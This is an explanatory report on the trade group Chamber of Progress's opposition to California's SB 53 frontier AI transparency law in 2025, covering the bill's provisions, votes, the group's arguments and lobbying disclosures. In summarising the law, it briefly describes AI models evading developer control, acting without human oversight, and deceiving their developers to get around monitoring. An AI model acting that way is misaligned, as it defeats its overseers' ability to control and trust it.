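# Chamber of Progress's opposition to California's SB 53 in 2025

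## The bill, the trade group and the path to the governor's signature

In 2025 Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry association, opposed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires the largest artificial intelligence developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, took the bill through both houses, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reported the next day that Chamber of Progress had called on Newsom to veto it.

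Chamber of Progress describes itself as center-left. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded it and was its chief executive in 2025. The news site Axios has called it a "tech advocacy coalition", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill*. It is easily confused with the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a general business lobby that also objected to SB 53. CalChamber registered as "oppose unless amended", which means that stated changes to the bill would lift its opposition, while Chamber of Progress registered outright opposition.

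### What the signed law requires

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the text that became law.

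Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, falls in share prices, and harm from information that is already publicly available in similar form. Discrimination, privacy violations and election deepfakes are therefore outside the definition, however widespread they become.

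Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic, and the safeguards it then applies
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
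- its management of risks from models that it uses only internally, including a model that gets around oversight

The law sets no minimum standard for how developers assess and manage the risks. They must explain "whether and how" they do so, in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's phrase, so a company with modest safeguards can comply by disclosing them. But a company that breaks its own published framework violates the law. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

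The second document is the transparency report, due whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card or model card, the technical documents that usually accompany a release. Large frontier developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

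Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency. Most incidents in the definition involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

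The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Contractors and most other staff are not protected. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticizes that narrowness with good reason, noting that aviation and rail law protects any employee or contractor who reports a hazard. But the article overstates the problem when its comparison table marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The act protects covered employees who have reasonable grounds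 to fear a catastrophe before anyone is hurt, as well as those who report that the company has broken its own framework. It does not protect reports of serious dangers that fall short of the catastrophic threshold and break no rule in the act.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement about its risks or does not follow its framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty provision covers only large frontier developers, so smaller developers have reporting duties but do not face this penalty.

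The act also plans for, but does not build, CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give university researchers and others access to computing power on a scale they now lack. According to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a 14-member consortium must deliver a design to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, but only if the Legislature appropriates money for the work. Legislators would also have to make any changes to the law's thresholds, because the state Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions every year, can only recommend new ones.

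### From the SB 1047 veto to a new bill

SB 53 followed Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, Wiener's broader AI safety bill, which Chamber of Progress had also opposed (*Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). In the veto message, Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. Newsom also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence. To provide that evidence, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie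 Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and how they address them, and that the state collect incident reports, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It favored independent evaluation and whistleblower protections that could cover dangerous but legal conduct. It also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines, and to keep any threshold open to revision.

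Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out. The bill's main steps follow, with dates and votes from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote | Chamber of Progress's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 | None on record |
| 28 May | Full Senate | 37–0 | None on record |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | Support if amended (to a prior version) |
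| 8 July | Wiener expands the bill | – | – |
| 16 July | Assembly Privacy Committee | 10–0 | Oppose |
| 5 September | Floor amendments narrow the bill | – | – |
| 11 September | Assembly Privacy Committee, second hearing | 12–1 | Oppose |
| 12 September | Full Assembly | 59–7 | – |
| 13 September | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 29–8 | – |
| 29 September | Newsom signs | – | Had called for a veto |

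The bill that the Senate passed 37–0 in May contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. It did not yet require frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports or incident reporting. It applied to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, and it contained little for a trade group to oppose. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the April hearing, noted that "no timely opposition" had arrived. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought the whistleblower section so restrictive that it might not protect any disclosure. Senators first voted on the transparency rules in September, when the bill passed 29–8.

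Wiener added those rules on 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group reported. The amended bill required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report major safety incidents, at that stage to the attorney general. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. It also noted that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked a bill of this kind, had recently failed in Congress.

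### When Chamber of Progress became an opponent

Chamber of Progress initially offered SB 53 conditional support. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for 1 July, which CalMatters carries in full, lists it as the only group under "Support if amended (to prior version)" and lists no opponents. The first record of its opposition appears fifteen days later, in the Privacy Committee's analysis of the expanded bill, which lists the group under "Oppose".

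The earlier entry should not be read as an endorsement, because it was conditional on amendments it does not specify and referred to a text that Wiener had already replaced. Still, it makes it hard to describe the group as hostile to the bill from the beginning. Between the two listings, the bill changed from a whistleblower and computing measure into a disclosure regime for the largest developers. That expansion is the obvious explanation for the group's switch, and the next section tests it against the letter Chamber of Progress sent in July.

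Negotiations over the summer narrowed the bill. Amendments on 2 September dropped a planned audit requirement, and more followed on 5 September. The changes made since July also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Together, the changes were extensive enough to send the bill back to committee. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Privacy Committee's chair, opened the hearing on 11 September by saying that the Assembly had "substantially amended" the bill on the floor since the July hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

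The September records are inconsistent about whether Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) omits the group from its list of opponents, which staff verified on 9 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis two days later includes it, but states that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the listing could be left over from July. The call for a veto that Lima-Strong reported is better evidence, because a group can only ask a governor to veto a bill that the Legislature has passed or is about to pass. Chamber of Progress probably never withdrew its opposition, and its absence from the Senate list is more likely a mistake.

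Newsom received the bill on 23 September and signed it six days later. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), included a joint statement from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who said the act moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report.

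## What Chamber of Progress argued, and how the arguments hold up

The transparency rules that Wiener added on 8 July explain why Chamber of Progress changed sides. In a letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which reproduced it in its July analysis, the group urged legislators to oppose SB 53 "based on its recent amendments". The group objected that the bill defined catastrophic risk too vaguely, that it used an arbitrary threshold to decide which developers to cover, that its safety documents would burden developers, especially startups, and that publication would expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Around the signing in September, the group added that the law would discourage entrepreneurs. It supported the bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute. Robert Singleton, speaking for the group, told the committee on 16 July, "We love CalCompute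 but remain opposed to the rest of the bill," according to the CalMatters transcript.

The letter addressed the text of 8 July. Wiener accepted committee amendments on 16 July and narrowed the bill again in September, so an objection that fitted the earlier text may not fit the law. According to the July analysis and a second one that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published in September, these were the main changes:

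| | 8 July text | Amendments agreed on 16 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations | Also over $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's foundation models, unless its protocol excluded them as low-risk | Same | Only models above 10^26 operations |
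| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Cause of the harm | An incident, scheme or course of conduct | Same | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists in one | Same | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audits | None | Annual from 2030 | None |
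| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

### The definition of catastrophic risk

Chamber of Progress argued that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds" and left whistleblowers and regulators too much room for interpretation. It quoted the bill as covering scenarios in which a model is "materially likely" to cause harm. That phrase is not in the 8 July definition, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities "will materially contribute" to the harm. It is also not in the earlier definition of "critical risk" that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) summarized for its April hearing. The misquotation hurts the letter's credibility more than its argument, because "material risk" is no more precise than "materially likely".

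The definition did set objective thresholds for casualties and damage, and it listed the capabilities that had to be involved. But it gave no figure for how probable the harm must be or how much the model must contribute to it, and the signed law still doesn't. The group was right on this point, because a developer and the attorney general could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic is "material".

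Chamber of Progress was less convincing when it warned that companies could face liability or investigation over what a model might enable. Its example was a model evading human control, but the paragraph it cited only required developers to describe how they test for that risk. Wiener told the committee on 16 July that the bill created no new liability for harms. Each developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a loose definition mostly leaves discretion with the company.

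A vague definition matters more when someone outside management applies it. The July text banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed such a risk. Wiener's September amendments narrowed both provisions. A statement made in good faith no longer counts as false if it was reasonable in the circumstances, and an employee who reports a risk must have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Those changes addressed much of the group's practical concern, although the committee had already widened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of casualties required.

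Chamber of Progress also doubted that the scenarios reflected what AI could do. By July 2025 the developers' own documents suggested otherwise. The committee's analysis quotes OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had disclosed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Neither document shows that a catastrophe was likely, but they make it hard to dismiss the risks as purely speculative. The committee also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dilemma such evidence creates. Early rules may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a relatively light requirement in the face of that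 dilemma, since it produces evidence without prescribing particular precautions.

### The compute-cost threshold

Chamber of Progress's second objection was to SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The 8 July text had no such threshold and covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. The figure came from the spring version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee had analyzed in April, and is separate from the $100 million revenue test agreed on 16 July. The group also wrote that the threshold determined "eligibility for protections", a phrase that suits a whistleblower bill much better than a disclosure bill. It almost certainly copied the passage from a letter about the earlier text.

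Supporters of the bill also made this kind of mistake. In a letter of 24 September, Encode (2025) and its allies told Newsom that developers would report safety incidents to the attorney general. Wiener had by then moved that job to the Office of Emergency Services, and they had named the correct office a page earlier in the same letter.

The underlying argument holds despite the error. Any test based on the scale of training can catch large but harmless systems and miss small but dangerous ones. Chamber of Progress proposed a threshold based on "model capabilities, deployment context, and specific use cases". The Working Group shared some of its doubts. It concluded, in a passage the committee quoted, that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. CalChamber, in its own letter, read the group's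 report as also confirming that small companies may build powerful and risky models. But the Working Group thought training compute might still be the most attractive of the cost-related measures, because others, including monetary cost, are hard to compare across developers. Its criticism therefore applies more strongly to the dollar threshold Wiener had dropped than to the count of operations that replaced it.

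The group did not address a practical problem with a capability test. A developer can estimate its use of computing power in advance, but it cannot be sure what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, and testing is one of the things developers must explain under the law. Under the July text, the attorney general had to consider three things when updating the definition of a covered developer: whether companies could know beforehand that the rules would apply to them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A capability test would do poorly on all three. A test based on specific uses has another weakness, since the makers of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with it.

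The law instead uses compute and revenue to decide which companies it covers, and requires the largest to set their own capability thresholds. The committee added that requirement on 16 July, after Chamber of Progress wrote its letter. The result resembles the initial filter the Working Group described and gives Chamber of Progress part of what it wanted.

The September amendments also mostly fixed the bill's coverage of harmless systems. Under the July version, a company that had trained one very large model would have had to account for all its foundation models, including small ones, unless it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The final text covers only models above the compute threshold, so it still misses dangerous models that take less computing power to train. At the 11 September hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener about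 malicious actors with revenue below $500 million. Wiener answered that the bill was "striking a balance", because startups do not have the resources of Google, Meta or OpenAI. That is a fair defense of the revenue threshold, but it implies that revenue measures a company's ability to comply and is a poor indicator of danger.

### The burden on startups and large developers

Chamber of Progress claimed that the bill required detailed plans for "every conceivable misuse scenario", at a heavy cost to startups. The July text did require developers to describe nine matters "in specific detail", from testing procedures to the security of model weights. But these concerned catastrophic risks, which are a small part of conceivable misuse. The final text also requires less detail. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the framework describes how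 the developer "approaches" each matter.

Of the group's four July objections, the concern about startups has the least force against the signed law, though it had some basis when the group wrote its letter. The 8 July text had no revenue threshold, so a young company with rich investors and few customers could have faced the same duties as Google. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that the bill would put no burden on smaller ones. That was true of nearly all startups, and the revenue thresholds of July and September then reduced the duties of most of the exceptions. Frontier developers below the final threshold have only lighter duties. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model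 itself.

Most of the burden therefore falls on a few large companies, which already did much of the required work. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as requiring a handful of powerful companies to publish safety policies and model cards that most already shared, "albeit inconsistently". Most of them, though not Meta, had also signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which obliges them to write such documents but not to publish them in full. The added burden for these companies is that they must publish on time and in a consistent form, and face penalties if they depart from what they published.

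A policy analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, in a passage quoted in Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, said that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and creates "a compliance minefield without clear standards". The first claim is broadly accurate. The attorney general can penalize a company for breaking its disclosure duties or its own framework, but not for damage its model does. Yet a law that penalized only tangible harm on this scale would apply only after a disaster.

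The "minefield" claim has weaker support. Because the state sets no standards, a company largely writes the rules by which the attorney general will judge it. The July amendments would also have capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000 and given the developer 30 days to correct a first one, so a company that published a report late could have avoided any penalty. The signed law replaced the tiered fines with fines of up to $1 million, scaled to severity. It is more lenient towards the worst violations than the July draft, but makes the fines for minor ones less predictable.

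### Trade secrets and security

Chamber of Progress feared that transparency reports would reveal business strategies to competitors and weaknesses to attackers. It acknowledged that developers could redact their documents, but argued that even describing the "character and justification" of a redaction might reveal sensitive information.

The July text of SB 53 already addressed the possibility that describing a redaction would expose the secret it protected. Developers had to describe what they had removed and why, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so they could keep the description vague where necessary. Chamber of Progress omitted this qualification when it quoted the requirement.

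A more serious problem is that a company may not know which details will help an attacker. The Working Group recognized this danger in a passage that CalChamber quoted to the committee. It advised that developers could publish general information about risks without undermining security, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who could fix them. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developer, which has an incentive to redact heavily, so the rule probably does more to protect secrets than to guarantee useful disclosure.

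Wiener made a larger concession in September. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they used only internally. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need the information. The summaries are exempt from the public records law. This change removed the bill's most commercially sensitive public disclosure, but in July the committee had called that disclosure particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. The public will now learn only what companies choose to disclose about that period.

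The group had a stronger case when it warned that publication raises "legal and reputational risks". Lily Li, a lawyer and founder of Metaverse Law, said in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive trade practices. Wiener's assurance that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms is correct about the act itself, but if Li is right, a company that publishes a safety commitment and breaks it may face lawsuits from customers as well as action by the attorney general.

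### The case for binding commitments

Supporters argued that SB 53 was needed because companies can abandon voluntary safety practices. They did not claim that it would introduce many new ones. The Secure AI Project coalition called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Adam Billen of Encode said at the September hearing that many developers had publicly committed to basic testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first legislation to hold them to those promises.

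Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the bill, explained why a company that already publishes its safety policies might want a law requiring it to. In a blog post quoted by IAPP, it warned that competition could otherwise tempt developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure work as their models grew more powerful. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes the results bears costs that a less careful rival avoids, but if disclosure is mandatory for both, neither gains an advantage by dropping it. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because rules that match its existing practice cost it less than they cost its competitors. That does not make the reasoning wrong, and the argument answers Chamber of Progress's claim that publication erodes a developer's competitive edge, at least among companies the law covers equally.

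The law only partly delivers what supporters promised. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification, so the act mainly prevents developers from retreating quietly. It may also encourage cautious lawyers to promise less from the start. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Working Group had expected transparency combined with third-party verification to create a "race to the top" in safety. The July amendments added annual third-party audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them in September to address opponents' concerns, making it harder to tell whether companies comply.

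Encode's letter to Newsom made a different argument, that earlier transparency and whistleblower rules for social media could have protected a generation of children. The comparison supports the point that companies may know about harms long before the public does, but it is a poor guide to what SB 53 covers, since most harms to young social media users would fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener acknowledged at the September hearing that even cases in which chatbots had encouraged children to kill themselves "may or may not" fall within the bill.

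### The prediction of a chill on entrepreneurship

Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in September but said little in public about the amended text. At the hearing on 11 September, Alicia Priego spoke for the group during the opposition's comments, only to align it with the other trade associations. Her comment confirms that the group's listing in the committee's analysis was current and not carried over from July.

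After the signing, the group focused on California's business climate. IAPP, drawing on Politico's reporting, wrote that Chamber of Progress had described the bill as imposing "sweeping restrictions" that would "chill" entrepreneurship in the state. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog that dismisses the claim as "lobbying boilerplate", quotes Singleton more fully. The claim in that quotation is weaker, saying only that the law "could send a chilling signal to the next generation of entrepreneurs".

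"Sweeping restrictions" does not fit SB 53, which does not prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model and places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Singleton's version is more plausible, because founders may worry that a state that regulates large developers today could regulate smaller ones later. The July letter went further, warning that the bill could push AI development "out of state or abroad". Wiener answered this well in September when he said that the law applies to companies that do business in California, wherever they have their headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas would therefore still have to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

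Others who favor light regulation were less worried. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, found that the law left room for experimentation but that its value would depend on how the state carried it out. Lima-Strong reported that Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, conceded that SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. Senator Scott Wiener's office published an endorsement from Darius Emrani, chief executive of the AI company Scorecard, who argued that transparency could speed up the safe deployment of AI agents. However, one founder's endorsement in a press release from the bill's author is weak evidence about founders in general. These judgments show that people sympathetic to business disagreed about the risk of a chill, but they all date from 2025, before the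 law took effect in January 2026. Only figures on compliance costs, enforcement and company departures since then could show whether a chill followed.

The companies with the most to lose from the law criticized it less than Chamber of Progress did. Meta called it "a positive step", according to Lima-Strong, and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards harmonization with the federal government. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI added the qualifier "if implemented correctly". Neither company had openly championed the bill. When Dixon asked in September why the large platforms had taken no position on it, Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them." Lima-Strong noted that the trade groups urging a veto, including Chamber of Progress, had some of these companies as members.

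## Lobbying filings, funders and allies

Some of the companies SB 53 regulates are also members of the trade groups that urged a veto, which raises the questions of who paid for Chamber of Progress's opposition and who decided on it. California's lobbying rules offer some help in finding out who paid, but almost none in finding out who made the decision.

### What the lobbying filings disclose

Every quarter, an organization that employs lobbyists in California must send the Secretary of State a lobbyist employer report. Under section 86116 of the Government Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 86116*, the report must give:

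- the total paid to each outside lobbying firm
- the total paid to the organization's own lobbyists
- other payments to influence legislation or state agencies, including overhead and pay for employees who spend at least 10 percent of their working time in any month on such work
- each campaign contribution of $100 or more to state officeholders and candidates, with its date and recipient
- a description of the organization's "specific lobbying interests"

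The California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory 2023 2024* explains that lobbying reports contain both the amounts paid and the measures lobbied, but the statute doesn't require filers to report how much they spent on each measure. Its rules for reporting a $100 campaign contribution are more exact.

Chamber of Progress's lobbying report for January to March 2026 lists the group's interests as 45 bills in a single string, followed by a state Law Revision Commission project on mergers and the conduct of dominant firms. California Target Book's *California Technology Innovation and Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), a page that tracks lobbying on another bill, reproduces the list. Dividing a quarterly total by 45 would not give a meaningful figure for each bill, since one may take weeks of work and another a single letter.

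The list of bill numbers also doesn't show which side the group took. According to CalMatters' *Chamber Of Progress*, the list includes SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance, which the group supported, and SB 947, on automated decisions in employment, which it opposed. An entry for SB 53 would therefore show that the group had lobbied on the bill, but not whether it wanted the bill amended or defeated. According to California Target Book, filings identify bills by number but not by legislative session, so a search for "SB 53" can also return filings about an unrelated earlier bill.

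Outside lobbying firms file separate reports, which come a little closer to showing spending per bill because they list what each client paid. In early 2026, for example, the City of Imperial paid one firm $9,000 for work on two bills, but the filing does not break that amount down by bill.

For SB 53, the timing of lobbying filings matters as much as their content. The deadlines below come from *Quarterly Disclosure Reports*, a chapter in the lobbying manual of the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which administers the disclosure rules.

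| Quarter of 2025 | Report due | Progress of SB 53 | Chamber of Progress's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 30 April 2025 | Wiener introduces the bill | None on record |
| April–June | 31 July 2025 | Senate passes the early version | Support if amended, as listed for the 1 July hearing |
| July–September | 31 October 2025 | Wiener adds the transparency rules; the bill passes and Newsom signs it | Oppose, then a call for a veto |
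| October–December | 31 January 2026 | The law awaits its start date | – |

All of the group's recorded opposition falls in the third quarter. The group did not have to disclose its lobbying spending for that quarter until a month after Newsom signed the bill. If its second-quarter report lists SB 53, the entry probably reflects its request for amendments to the spring version.

Committee analyses and hearing transcripts record positions but not payments. Chamber of Progress's filings in Cal-Access, the California Secretary of State's public database, are needed to establish how much it paid in each quarter of 2025, which lobbyists and firms it paid, which reports name SB 53, and how much it spent in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Without those figures, there is no basis for saying whether its spending rose or fell in 2025. Even with them, the cost of opposing SB 53 would remain unknown, because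 the totals cover every bill and agency the group lobbied.

The totals would be fairly broad. An organization that qualifies as a lobbyist employer must report all "other payments to influence" unless a specific exception applies, according to a summary of a 2026 FPPC advice letter. But the 10 percent rule leaves out staff who work on a bill only occasionally, such as a policy analyst who spends a day on an article against it.

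Singleton and Priego, speaking for Chamber of Progress, could do little more than state its position on SB 53. At each Assembly Privacy Committee hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses per side to speak for two minutes each and asked everyone else for a name, an organization and a position. The CalMatters transcript shows that CalChamber and TechNet, a network of technology executives, took the opposition's two places in July.

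### The other opponents

By September, the listed opponents were all associations. For the September 11 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five outright opponents: Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the software alliance BSA, which appears as the "Business Software Association". Four more registered as "oppose unless amended": CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association. No frontier developer appears on either list, and Anthropic was among the more than 50 entries in support, though three of those entries are variants of Encode's name.

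The committee cautioned that some listings might be out of date, which is more likely for some groups than for others. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet discussed the 5 September amendments by date in a joint letter, and Priego's comment confirmed the entry for Chamber of Progress. The entries for the other outright opponents may be older. The Bay Area Council, whose representative had spoken against the bill in July, no longer appeared on either list.

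The groups that asked for amendments had already won several. In July Ronak Daylami of CalChamber told the committee that its members were "heavily concerned" about mandatory audits, and Robert Boykin of TechNet objected that the bill would cover all of a company's models once one crossed the compute threshold. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin voted to advance the bill but urged Wiener to spend the next two months working with its opponents. The September amendments removed the audits and limited the law to models above the threshold. In their joint letter, the three associations credited Wiener with "meaningful improvements", citing less detail in the safety framework and the use of summaries in transparency reports. Irwin voted for the bill again in September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), as did the committee's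 vice-chair, Diane Dixon, who had questioned Wiener about smaller developers.

The associations still wanted further changes, most of which Wiener did not make:

| What the three associations wanted | What the September text provides |
|---|---|
| Coverage based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Compute threshold, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| No responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified | No general exemption; excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute |
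| No duty to justify redactions | Duty remains, as far as the reason for the redaction allows |
| An end to quarterly summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Reliance on existing whistleblower law | Separate protections for employees who work on critical safety incidents |
| More flexibility in the 15-day incident deadline | Deadline remains, but developers can amend a report later |
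| At least 60 days to correct a violation | No correction period |
| Enforcement only for material failures | Penalties scaled to severity, up to $1 million per violation |

The associations exaggerated how strict the bill was in some of these complaints. They described the quarterly schedule as fixed, although a developer could choose another reasonable one, and presented the maximum penalty as the fine for a "possible paperwork error". Their request for time to correct mistakes was stronger, because the September amendments had removed the correction period that the July version gave for minor first violations. Their request about modified models also had merit, because a company that releases its model's weights cannot control what others do with them. A clearer line between the company's duties and theirs would have made the law easier to apply.

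Chamber of Progress and CalChamber both disliked the bill's size tests, but for nearly opposite reasons. Chamber of Progress said the bill would burden startups. CalChamber's group complained that it exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which partly addressed the first complaint but strengthened the second. Both groups wanted a test based on the model's risks, which might well have brought some small companies back under the law. Chamber of Progress never explained how it would reconcile such a test with its concern for startups.

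After the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 13 September, the Legislature could no longer amend the bill. "Oppose unless amended" was no longer a practical position, because Newsom could only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Lima-Strong reported that Chamber of Progress called for a veto, which was consistent with the outright opposition it had registered in July. The call also suggests that none of Wiener's concessions over the summer, including the higher revenue threshold, had satisfied the group.

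### Who funded the group, and who set its position

Chamber of Progress says in its National Law Review profile that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions", that it does not speak for individual partners, and that it keeps to its principles when they disagree. This is the group's own account, and it rules out only formal control. A company can also influence an association by deciding whether to renew its funding. Companies also tend to fund groups that already agree with them, so their positions could match without anyone giving an instruction.

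Chamber of Progress's partner list names companies but not what each one pays. Its federal tax return, Form 990, reports total revenue, but the public version of a trade association's return does not have to identify contributors. Even complete 2025 versions of both documents would therefore not show how much each company contributed or who chose the group's position on SB 53.

Lima-Strong referred to members shared among several trade groups but did not specify which company belonged to which group. Committee staff did not list Chamber of Progress's partners or revenue. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI funded it in 2025, and Kovacevich's past career at Google is not evidence either way.

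Anthropic backed the bill, Meta and OpenAI spoke mildly of the signed law, and none of the three publicly joined Chamber of Progress in calling for a veto. It would be most useful to know whether Anthropic was a paying partner in 2025, because if it was, the group openly opposed a bill that one of its funders supported. If it was not, Anthropic's support for the bill is not evidence about the group's independence.

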